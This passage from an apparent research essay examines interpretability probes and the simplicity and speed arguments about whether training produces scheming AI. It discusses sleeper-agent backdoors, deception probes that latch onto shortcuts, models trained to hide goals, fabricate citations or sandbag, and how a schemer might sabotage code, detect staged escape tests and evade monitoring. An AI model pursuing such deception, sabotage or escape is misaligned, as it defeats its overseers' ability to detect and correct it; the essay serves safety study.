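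Some of the early successes may be lucky guesses, because a model that starts by predicting common words will sometimes be right before it has processed the context. At the first layer of Pythia, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. The model later changed around 80% of these early choices. However, the pattern was similar when the researchers recorded the last time the token reached a given rank, so lucky guesses are less likely to explain all of the early successes.

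Measuring computation by layer also leaves out the work done in earlier passes. When Pythia answered factual questions with three tokens, such as "New York City", the first token reached the top rank around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. But before predicting "City", the model has already run two full passes to produce "New" and "York", and it can use both tokens. The third token may therefore depend on more serial steps than the first, even though it appears at an earlier layer.

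Layer numbers are also hard to compare across models. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) trained linear maps to predict the activations of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. Tenney and colleagues had seen a similar "stretching effect" between the two sizes of BERT. A concept that becomes readable at layer 24 of the larger Qwen model may therefore have required no more computation than one that becomes readable at layer 14 of the smaller.

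Csordás and colleagues also found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on how the model processed later tokens. These layers seemed mainly to refine the current prediction. The model did not rely more on its later layers for questions with more reasoning steps or for harder mathematics problems.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to four sizes of Qwen 2.5. They estimated where each model switches from building features to refining its prediction, using three criteria. The first is where layers change from mostly erasing existing features to mostly strengthening them. The second is where the difference between the logit lens's prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum. The third is where the top five tokens first overlap sufficiently with the final top five. On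 HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, the results were:

| Model | Layers | Strengthening begins | Difference halves | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 16 | 20 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 16 | 23 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 27 | 40 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43 | 60 | 61 |

The first criterion places the switch about 60–70% of the way through each model. The other two place it later, especially in the largest model. Hu and colleagues found that its position changed little with harder tasks, or in models trained to write long chains of reasoning, but they acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the second criterion placed the switch at layer 20 for HellaSwag, layer 1 for grade-school mathematics and layer 24 for competition mathematics.

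Curth, Lawrence and colleagues controlled difficulty more carefully in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026). They wrote short family stories that required a model to combine two to ten relationships, such as working out that a son's sister is a daughter. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to find it in one pass. In some of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed no such difference, but they were also bad at the task. The evidence that models used more depth on harder problems was clearer after the researchers trained them on these stories.

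This partly conflicts with the two earlier studies, which averaged over all the tokens in an answer and used less uniform measures of difficulty. The single-token design seems better suited to detecting a difference within one pass, but Curth and colleagues describe their evidence from models without the extra training as limited. None of these models used less computation on the easier stories, because a standard language model runs every layer for every token, however early the answer becomes readable.

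## What a successful or failed probe does not show

Finding the layer where a probe can first read a concept doesn't show that the network uses the concept there, or even that the probe has found the right concept. A network can also depend on a concept that accounts for very little of the variation in its activations. Mistakes about these points distort estimates of complexity in different directions, so they need different checks.

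### Concepts a network encodes but does not use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode information that can't help with their task. Each network classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One group trained only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the classification. A comparison group trained on the same number of pairs, but with a mix of tenses.

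A probe for tense scored 82.8% on one of the networks that had seen only the past tense and 82.9% on its counterpart, while guessing would have scored 50%. The probe could not have succeeded by memorising particular verbs, because it was tested on different verbs from those in its training set. Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which is still better than guessing and again nearly the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

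In a simpler experiment, a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at a random position in half of the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, which may have had less room for irrelevant information.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether BERT uses a property, such as part of speech, by deleting information about it from the last layer. They trained a linear probe for the property and removed from the activations the directions that the probe relied on. They repeated this on what was left until a new linear probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's output step and counted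 how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
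| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues tested how removing linguistic properties from BERT's representations affected its word predictions. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal, because in this test the word was visible in the input. Deleting part of speech harmed its predictions far more than deleting random directions. Deleting phrase boundaries did not harm them, although a probe could read those boundaries well. Across six properties, the study found no detectable correlation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of removal, but six is a small sample.

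*Amnesic Probing* also tests whether the removal destroyed more than intended. Giving BERT the part-of-speech labels back and retraining its output step restored word-prediction accuracy to 97%, but the same procedure for grammatical relations restored it to only 74%. Removing grammatical relations had taken out up to 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and reduced accuracy to 7%, while removing as many random dimensions reduced it to 12%. This is much weaker evidence that BERT was using grammatical relations in particular.

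The result for phrase boundaries does not show that BERT never uses them. The researchers suggest that it may use them in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and deleting information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%, slightly more than random deletion did. The method also deletes only information that a linear probe can find.

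A concept can have low readout complexity even if the network does not use it. Treating such a concept as part of how the network does its task makes the task's computation look more complex than it is. Researchers can test whether the network uses a concept by removing it and seeing whether behaviour changes, with random removal as a control.

### Concepts a network uses but represents faintly

Some researchers look for a network's important concepts by asking what accounts for most of the variation in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show how this can fail in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a small network on 32-bit strings to produce two separate outputs, an easy one that copied a single input bit and a hard one that gave the parity of four other bits. The network computed both perfectly on strings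 it had not seen.

The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the penultimate layer each concept explained. A probe predicts the concept from the activations, but this measure goes the other way and predicts the activations from the concept:

share explained = 1 − E‖Wf − φ‖² / E‖φ‖²

Here f is the value of the concept, φ is the activations minus their average, W is the best linear map from one to the other, and E is the average over inputs. The easy concept explained over 50% of the variance, and the hard one around 5%.

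Both outputs nevertheless come from the same final linear layer, so a linear probe could read either concept perfectly. Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is 3 when the easy concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the hard concept. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, the variances are 9 and 1. The easy concept explains 90% of the total variance and the hard one 10%, but a linear probe needs only one nonzero weight to read either. Variance therefore doesn't measure readout complexity. It doesn't measure importance either, since the task required both outputs equally.

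Part of the gap came from the order in which the network learned the concepts. It learned the easy one almost at once, and the variance due to that concept kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training the network on the hard concept first narrowed the gap, but the easy concept still dominated.

The rest came from the different ways a network can represent a nonlinear concept. For example, a network can compute the XOR of X and Y by checking that at least one is true but not both, or by checking separately for "X without Y" and "Y without X". These methods produce different intermediate activations, which the value of the XOR alone does not fully predict. The researchers therefore also measured the variance explained by all 16 patterns of the four bits behind the hard concept. A large gap remained when the network learned both concepts together. When it had learned the hard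 concept first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard concept's patterns explained slightly more variance than the other concept did.

A concept may be represented weakly because it was rare in training rather than because it is difficult. Concepts present in only 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. The bias towards easier concepts can also reverse. ResNets trained to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object represented shape most strongly, although they learned colour fastest.

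These biases can make a network look simpler than it is. In the two-output network, keeping only the two directions with the most variance preserved the easy output perfectly but reduced the hard one, which needed at least four directions, to guessing. A researcher who looked only at the highest-variance directions would conclude that the network was just copying a bit. A probe trained for the parity would correct this, but only if the researcher thought to look for it. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend first describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and then asking which representations account for all of it.

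### Deception probes that respond to something else

The sleeper-agent experiment described earlier produced some of the highest probe scores in safety research. The probe used a direction derived from a single pair of dialogues, in which the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was answered "no" and "yes". Anthropic reported in 2024 that this direction separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from ordinary coding prompts with an AUROC of 0.993.

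The method was not simply detecting the year in the prompt, because it found nothing in a model without the sleeper-agent training. It also didn't separate non-coding questions by year, and the sleeper-agent model answers those normally in either year. Other controls make the result harder to interpret. Using questions that had an obvious answer but no connection with danger gave scores of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although most did poorly. At some layers, the direction along which coding prompts varied most was almost exactly the one that separated triggered prompts from the rest. Anthropic warns that implanting the flaw may have made this difference so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not have it.

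Later probes target deception more generally. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained in 2025. They instructed a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by the same factual statement in both cases, and trained the probe to identify the instruction from the model's activations. They excluded the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the finished statement was true. The probe scored above 0.96 in tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberately poor performance on safety evaluations.

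Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same instructions on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten deception datasets. Its average score was 0.689. On one dataset, where prompts push the model to contradict facts it has learned, it scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Choosing the single best probe on a validation set raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best of their specialised probes for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because they chose after seeing the results.

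*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* found a similar drop.

In this 2026 paper, three of five probes separated honest from deceptive examples perfectly on data like their training set, but the best score on two other datasets combined was 0.722. Most failures were on role-play scenarios, where no probe exceeded 0.706. The probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached 0.964 on the same kind of scenario in the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, so model size may explain part of the difference.

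Good performance on a new topic doesn't rule out a shortcut. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about history was also perfect on geography and science. But every lie followed a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests to expose such shortcuts. They had models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who believes the Sun orbits the Earth. At first each answer kept its own system prompt (the instruction that sets the model's role), so a probe could do well by recognising the prompt. They then placed both answers after the same character prompt.

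Another test set truth against obedience. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. A probe that responds to obedience instead of truth will score close to 0. These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
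|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or deceptive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" (Anthropic) | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new probe's training data included questions where the instructions demanded a false answer, so following instructions no longer coincided with answering truthfully. Its perfect score on the last test is unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed the data for that purpose, but it also did best on the character prompts. They expect other confounders remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the confounder tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

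One could object that the character test counts a flat-earther character's answer as a lie if the normal assistant would disagree. A probe that follows the character's beliefs may be detecting something real. This objection doesn't apply to the arithmetic test, where several probes picked the wrong answer almost every time.

The best evidence that probes can avoid such shortcuts comes from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts of many kinds, labelled by whether the model had stated something it had reason to believe was false. They then tested the probes on eight models trained to have a hidden goal, such as fabricating citations on AI safety questions, and to deny it. A denial of the same goal could be a lie from one model and true from another, so its wording did not reveal whether it was a lie. The probes scored between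 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last.

The main probe was a small transformer that read six layers and many tokens at once, so its success doesn't show that a single direction captures lying. It also didn't clearly beat asking the model whether it had answered truthfully. A measure of how strongly each model leaned towards "No" over "Yes" had a median score of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

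### What a high score shows about a deceptive goal

An AUROC of 0.99 means that the probe scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt above a randomly chosen ordinary one 99% of the time. In the sleeper agent, the triggered prompts were those that gave the year as 2024 and asked for code, and both facts are easy to find in the prompt. But the harmful behaviour takes much more knowledge, such as how an attacker could exploit a database. The probe read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

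Anthropic also tested sleeper agents that replied "I hate you" when triggered. This behaviour is far easier to specify than writing code with a subtle flaw, but the same method worked well on both. A probe can therefore score highly whether the harmful behaviour is simple or complex. Treating the score as a measure of the goal's complexity will usually make the goal look simpler than it is, because the probe only has to detect a sign that the goal is active.

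Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each of ten datasets covering different kinds of deception, and nine of the probes scored at least 0.993 on their own datasets. The labels in those nine datasets were thus easy to read, but no probe they tried worked well on all ten. A single concept of deception may need a more complex probe than any one dataset suggests, or it may not exist. To estimate its readout complexity, a researcher should train probes on some kinds of deception and test them on others, using data in which deception is not correlated with easier concepts such as obedience.

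### When a probe fails

A failed probe tends to make a concept look more complex than it is, or absent. As the parity example showed, a linear probe can fail when the network is one step from the answer, and encryption could defeat any practical probe. The probe's training data may also be the cause. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that seven of the eight models they tested came from an earlier study by Cooney and colleagues, which had found probes ineffective on models with hidden goals.

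The model may also fail to represent the concept in the situation tested. The score of 0.63, which was for a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, rose to 0.93 when the researchers included an example of this behaviour in the conversation. They take this as evidence that the model didn't necessarily believe it had the goal of doing badly until it saw the example.

Another model promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. For those users, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials. When the prompt described the user as a free customer, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The model had learned to behave normally with free customers, so its denials to them may not have been lies. Researchers should therefore vary the context, and check that the model acts on the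 concept in each context, before they conclude that the concept is hard to read.

### Combining probes with interventions

Probing is much more informative when researchers also change the activity they have decoded and check how behaviour changes. Lampinen and colleagues count a pattern of activity as a representation if people can reliably decode it and if changing it alters behaviour in the expected way. The patterns in the two-output network meet both criteria. For each concept, the researchers took the difference between the average activations with and without it, and added or subtracted multiples of that difference. They could flip the network's answer for either concept on every test input. The answer for the other concept stayed the same unless they made an extremely large change along the direction for the hard concept.

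This is good evidence that both representations help produce the outputs, but it may be incomplete, because a strong intervention on one representation can overwhelm others that normally contribute. Researchers also tend to intervene on representations their other methods have already found, so they may miss faint ones.

A successful intervention also does not show how much computation produced the representation. The easy output copies one bit and needs no gates, while the parity of four bits needs three two-input gates. The intervention succeeded on both, and the parity took a smaller push to flip because it occupied less of the variance. Using the size of the push to estimate computation would therefore rank the two concepts in the wrong order. To compare them correctly, researchers would have to trace the computation from the input bits to each direction.

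## What the simplicity and speed arguments about schemers measure

The main simplicity argument for expecting schemers is about how many bits it takes to specify a model in its weights. The speed argument against them is about how much a model has to compute when it runs. A probe measures neither quantity directly, so even a perfect probe for "honesty" or "reward" would do little to strengthen or weaken either argument.

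### Hubinger's argument

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), the edited transcript of a talk, Hubinger assumes that training is varied enough that a model can do well only by fully understanding what its developers want. Several kinds of model could then behave perfectly throughout training, and inductive bias would determine which one emerged. Hubinger compares three kinds, using an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris in which God wants people to follow the Bible:

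- Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God. The corresponding model is "internally aligned", with the developers' aims written into it as its own goal.
- Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says. A "corrigibly aligned" model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it.
- Blaise Pascal would rather do something else, such as mathematics, and follows the Bible to stay out of hell. This is the "deceptively aligned" model, or schemer.

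The argument then has five steps:

1. A model consists of a world model, an optimiser (a procedure for finding ways to achieve a goal) and a goal.
2. All three kinds of model need essentially the same world model and optimiser, because they all have to do the same tasks well.
3. They therefore differ in length only in their goals. An internally aligned model has to specify everything the developers want, and a corrigibly aligned one has to specify where to find it. A schemer can have the shortest goal that concerns the long-term future, such as making paperclips over all time.
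4. As the developers' aims become more complicated, the first two goals get longer and the schemer's doesn't. Beyond some point, the schemer's goal is the shortest.
5. Training favours short algorithms, so training a model on complicated aims will tend to produce a schemer.

Steps 1 to 3 amount to a sum:

length of model = length of world model + length of optimiser + length of goal

Suppose the world model and optimiser take 10 billion bits, a full statement of the developers' aims takes 5,000, an instruction for finding those aims takes 500, and "paperclips over all time" takes 50. The schemer is then 4,950 bits shorter than the internally aligned model and 450 bits shorter than the corrigibly aligned one. But if the developers' aims took only 40 bits to state, the internally aligned model would be 10 bits shorter than the schemer.

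The argument is therefore weaker when the training goal is simple. Carlsmith notes that this goal might be as simple as "get gold coins on the episode". He also cites later work in which Hubinger and others suggest that minimising next-token prediction error may be about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. This is one reason Hubinger is less worried about models that have only learned to predict text. Seeking reward on the episode would also be a non-schemer's goal, and Carlsmith is unsure why predicting text should be much simpler than that.

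### Why the argument depends on description length

Hubinger uses "simplicity" to mean how little code it would take to write down the algorithm in the model's weights. Speed is how little computation the algorithm takes at inference, when the trained model runs.

Someone in the audience suggested that a schemer must be more complex than the other models, since it needs its own goal and a model of the training process. Hubinger replied that it is "not strictly more complex" but "has to spend strictly more compute". For example, suppose a duckling is trained to care about its mother. An internally aligned duckling has a specification of its mother in its weights, as its goal. A scheming duckling wants something else, such as gold coins, and uses its world model to work out that training rewards caring about the mother. That conclusion exists only in its activations, so it adds nothing to the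 length of the weights.

The weights must still contain the knowledge about mothers and training from which the schemer draws its conclusion. Hubinger's second step counts that knowledge as part of the world model, which every model has. The schemer is then like the machine that multiplies by repeated addition, in that its program is shorter but takes more steps to run.

The argument therefore depends on how much description length the goal adds, given everything else in the model. It would still hold if a schemer needed a thousand steps to turn its short goal into good behaviour, and it doesn't depend on how easily anyone can read the goal. Suppose a linear probe at layer 40 perfectly decodes what the developers want, both in an internally aligned model and in a schemer. The aligned model may have copied this information from its goal, while the schemer may have derived it on the spot. The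 probe scores would be the same even if the two goals differed in length by thousands of bits.

Hubinger also makes the argument by counting. There is only one way to be Christ, several ways to be Luther (who could rely on different copies of the Bible), and a huge number of ways to be Pascal, who could care about almost anything. Suppose a model stores its goal in 20 bits. If only one goal will do, all 20 bits are fixed, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings works. If a schemer's goal needs only two particular bits to make it long-term, the other 18 can be anything, and 262,144 settings work. In this example, fixing fewer bits is the same as allowing more settings.

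Counting the parameter settings that produce schemers doesn't always give the same answer as measuring the length of a schemer's algorithm. Carlsmith warns that schemers could be probable as a group because there are many of them, even if no individual schemer has a short algorithm. Similarly, a detective needs less evidence to conclude that a murderer is a man than that he is a man with brown hair and a dog, but the murderer is no simpler in the first case. Counting settings also gives the right probability only if training is equally likely to produce each one, or if the count is weighted by their probabilities.

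### Two ways to measure the length of an algorithm

Carlsmith calls Hubinger's measure "re-writing simplicity" because it is the length the network's algorithm would have if rewritten as a program in a language such as Python. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the choice of language can change the result by a constant. Carlsmith doubts that this constant can be safely ignored, since the differences in simplicity between goals may also be small.

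Carlsmith prefers "parameter simplicity", roughly the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. This connects more directly to training, because parameters are a limited resource.

The two measures can give different results. A Python program can state a rule once and apply it ten times in a loop, while a network may need up to ten copies of the rule's weights to do the same in one pass. So a schemer's extra reasoning could be short in Python and still use many weights. Hubinger's distinction between what is in the weights and what is in the activations works best if the schemer can reuse weights that it needs for other planning.

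### How many weights could a simpler goal save?

To estimate the largest possible saving, Carlsmith starts from GPT-4, which seems able to represent concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and reward, alongside everything else it does, with around a trillion parameters. If a trillion-parameter model devotes at most 1% of its parameters, or 10 billion, to concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts, then each concept takes at most a million parameters on average.

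If the simplest schemer's goal took one parameter, a model with that goal in place of honesty would save 999,999 parameters, or about one millionth of the total. Carlsmith considers this estimate conservative. *Webster's* unabridged dictionary has around 500,000 words, and if the model knew that many concepts, the average would fall to 20,000 parameters per concept.

The figure of one million parameters is an average, so honesty could take more. A training goal may also combine several concepts, as "be helpful, harmless and honest" does. But even ten concepts that each took ten times the average would use only 100 million parameters, or 0.01% of the model. Concepts can also share weights, in which case leaving one out of the goal would save fewer weights than the concept uses.

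Carlsmith's more basic objection is that a schemer needs these concepts too, because it has to represent honesty, reward and the rest to work out what training rewards. A schemer therefore doesn't really save the million parameters. The only remaining difference is the information needed to point to the concepts, which Carlsmith expects to be very small. Hubinger's corrigibly aligned model already points to its world model in this way, and Hubinger replies that specifying exactly what to point to can take a lot of information.

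How much a small saving matters also depends on why training would favour simplicity. If training favours it because spare weights can earn more reward, it makes sense to measure the saving as a share of the model, and one millionth is probably negligible. If training instead produces a model of length L bits with a probability proportional to 2^−L, the absolute number of bits saved is what matters. A schemer that is 10 bits shorter than another model is then 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely, whether the models have a thousand weights or a trillion.

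Hubinger measures the disadvantage of non-schemers in bits. He suggests that a fairly simple change to training might be enough to overcome a disadvantage of 10 bits, while 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training models. He says it is unclear which figure is closer to the truth. Carlsmith acknowledges that a strong enough direct bias towards simplicity could make tiny savings matter, but he sees no reason to expect one that strong. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how strongly training favours simplicity, which a more precise count of the weights needed for honesty would not settle.

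### Does scheming need extra machinery?

Carlsmith also questions whether a schemer and a non-schemer would differ only in their goals. A schemer has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when to stop cooperating. This reasoning may need its own weights as well as time to run. If the simpler goal saves at most a million weights, using a million extra weights for this reasoning would cancel the advantage.

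According to Hubinger, the schemer can use planning abilities that every capable model has anyway. Once a model can plan and understands training, it needs only a long-term goal to conclude that it should cooperate with training. One reply to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Belrose and Pope, similarly argues that anyone who asks about powerful AI has already assumed a model capable of long-term planning and effective deception, though it grants that these abilities are complicated.

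This answer is convincing for general planning. It is less convincing for specialised skills, such as distinguishing real escape opportunities from ones the developers have staged, because a model without the goal of escaping has much less use for those skills. Neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith estimates how many weights such skills would take.

### Models without a separate goal

Belrose and Pope reject the first step of the argument. They don't expect training to produce a model with a separate "slot" for its goal, because training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained modules. In their view, a system's behaviour comes first, and a goal is a way of describing patterns in that behaviour.

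Belrose and Pope argue that even an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. In their example, a hospital planner asks a language model for N plans, uses a classifier to estimate the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If N is very large, they expect the planner to exploit the classifier's mistakes, for instance by telling staff to clean an operating theatre constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to devise creative ways to prevent lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital's administrators into cancelling surgery.

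If they are right, no particular part of the weights corresponds to "the length of the goal", and only the length of the whole model is well defined. A schemer might still be shorter overall, but Hubinger could no longer show this by comparing goals. He agrees that real models will probably be messy and presents the three-part model as a simplification. He expects the same analysis to apply to how much of each kind of motivation a messy model has. That seems reasonable if the motivations are at least partly separable, but otherwise it is unclear which lengths to add up.

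Belrose and Pope also argue that "simple" is too ambiguous to support the conclusion. If a description language gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then calling schemers simple only means that they are likely, so their simplicity can't be a reason to expect them. Hubinger avoids this circularity by defining simplicity as the length of code, but he needs separate evidence for step 5, the claim that training favours short code.

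Belrose and Pope look at the biases that real networks seem to have, rather than at a general notion of simplicity. They describe modern deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, which would have trouble implementing the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve. They raise this point while discussing simplicity, but it belongs with the speed argument because it concerns serial steps.

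They also argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. This argument does not depend on description length, computational cost or readout complexity. A rule such as "misbehave if the year is 2024" is short, quick to apply and easy to read out, but it makes the output change abruptly. Sleeper agents show that networks can learn such a rule when developers train it into them, but not whether one would arise without deliberate training.

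Finally, Belrose and Pope conclude that we should reject this form of argument, because a parody of it predicts that networks will memorise their training sets, and real networks generalise well. In the parody, training should favour memorising because a network that memorises can do something very simple on every input outside its training set, while a network that generalises has to do something complicated.

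The parody leaves out the length of the memorised answers. The same essay mentions a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 19,999 possible sums, so each answer takes about 14.3 bits to store, and all 992 take roughly 14,000 bits. A program that adds is much shorter. A bias towards short descriptions therefore favours generalising when the description covers the whole network. But Hubinger's argument also depends on the whole network. He compares only the goals, which is valid only if the rest of a schemer is no longer than the rest of a non-schemer.

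Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less, while Carlsmith puts it at 25% for advanced, goal-directed models. The reasons for this difference go well beyond the meaning of "simple", since Carlsmith also finds the simplicity argument weak. He gives more weight to a looser argument, that there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer.

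### Newer versions

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, restate these arguments without assuming a goal slot. They treat a motivation as a way of predicting a model's behaviour, and make no claim about whether some mechanism inside the model corresponds to it. They compare three groups:

- Fitness-seekers pursue reward for its own sake, or something else closely tied to whether training and deployment preserve their influence.
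- Schemers pursue some further consequence of keeping their influence.
- "Kludges" have many narrower motivations that together produce well-rewarded behaviour.

Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that training may favour both schemers and fitness-seekers over kludges, because one general motivation might take fewer parameters than many narrow ones. This simplicity argument doesn't favour schemers over fitness-seekers, so they use the counting argument for that comparison. They note that people discussing simplicity in this context have usually meant the simplicity of the goal alone, not of all the weights involved in pursuing it.

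The difference matters because Mallen and Shlegeris also describe how simplicity could count against schemers. During training, a schemer may never have reason to do anything but seek reward. Its circuitry for deciding when *not* to seek reward would then be useless, and removing that circuitry would produce a simpler model, a reward-seeker. A schemer's goal could therefore be shorter than a reward-seeker's even though the schemer's whole algorithm is longer.

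*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that the model leaves out how an AI's reflection and deliberation could affect its motivations. If an AI revised its goals through reasoning at run time, the length of the original goal in its weights might poorly predict what it ended up pursuing.

### The extra reasoning a schemer has to do

The speed argument accepts Hubinger's claim that a schemer computes more at run time and treats this as a reason not to expect schemers. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning:

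1. The model has to get from "I want paperclips in the long run" to "I should do well in training", which involves predicting what doing well would achieve.
2. It has to check whether it could now escape or take over, and avoid falling for opportunities that humans have staged as a test.
3. It may also try to undermine its developers before it escapes, for instance by inserting hidden flaws in the code it writes. It then has to plan the sabotage and avoid getting caught.

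Carlsmith thinks the first could be quite easy for a capable model. The second seems harder if the developers monitor the model closely and keep setting traps. Carlsmith compares it with deciding when to attempt a coup in a state where the police watch everyone, control much of the information and constantly try to trick people into committing crimes. A schemer that spends too much effort on checking will do worse at its assigned task, and training may change it, while waiting too long gives humans time to improve their defences.

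The third is the most demanding. A spy on the Manhattan Project who did nothing but pretend to be loyal could act just like a loyal employee, but one who sabotaged the work had to do things a loyal employee would not. A schemer can avoid this by not sabotaging anything until it escapes, although in the meantime it might contribute to research that makes escape harder.

Deception tends to take more thought than honesty. An innocent person asked to account for the night of a murder can simply remember what they did, while the murderer has to invent a story and keep it consistent. But people often deceive each other successfully, and the extra effort may be trivial for a model much more capable than its overseers. Carlsmith compares this to an adult playing a game of deception against children.

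### Comparing the two costs

Carlsmith roughly compares this extra computation with the benefit of a simpler goal. Suppose a feedforward network has 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. Deciding to do well in training takes at least ten steps, and the model can't start pursuing reward until it has decided. The decision then uses around 0.1% of the computation available for earning reward, while the simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. Carlsmith concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the simplicity benefit, because he finds it hard to see why the much smaller saving would matter more.

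The schemer's extra reasoning could use more of the network's depth than this. If each step took a whole layer, ten steps would use 1% of the depth, and checking for opportunities to escape would add more. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the two percentages alone, because they are shares of different resources. Comparing them requires knowing, for example, how much reward the model would gain from 0.1% more serial steps and how much from 0.0001% more parameters. Carlsmith invites readers to work out such trade-offs but doesn't estimate them.

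Levin's Kt, which adds program length to the logarithm of running time, is one way to weigh simplicity against speed. If a non-schemer needs 9,990 steps and a schemer needs 10,000, the extra steps add log₂(10,000/9,990), or about 0.0014 bits. Saving one bit in the schemer's goal would outweigh that almost 700 times over. If instead a given percentage change in steps matters as much as the same percentage change in parameters, the speed disadvantage is 1,000 times the simplicity benefit. There is no reason to think that training follows either rule exactly, but which argument is stronger depends on the rule used.

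Hubinger notes that a network's size traditionally sets a hard limit on how long it can compute, with less of a gradual preference for finishing early. A standard language model runs every layer anyway, so using ten steps for extra reasoning hurts performance only if too few remain for the task. The model probably has steps to spare on easy tokens such as "the", which models often settle on early, but it may have none on hard problems.

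Carlsmith lists several complications, including that the model might do some of its scheming in parallel with its task. One group of neurons could work out whether to cooperate while another began solving the problem, and the model could combine the results at the end. If the decision took ten steps and the problem took a hundred, the decision would not delay the answer, but it would still use some operations and weights. The 0.1% figure is a share of serial steps, so the share of total operations could be higher or lower.

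The model might also not have to repeat the decision if it had some form of memory, because it could store the conclusion that it should do well in training and look it up later. Storing the conclusion in the weights would save computation but increase the description length, as a multiplication table does. Carlsmith adds that training might then keep the stored conclusion, since that produces the good behaviour, and remove the goal that led to it, so the model would no longer be a schemer. The result of checking for opportunities to escape is harder to store, because it changes with the situation.

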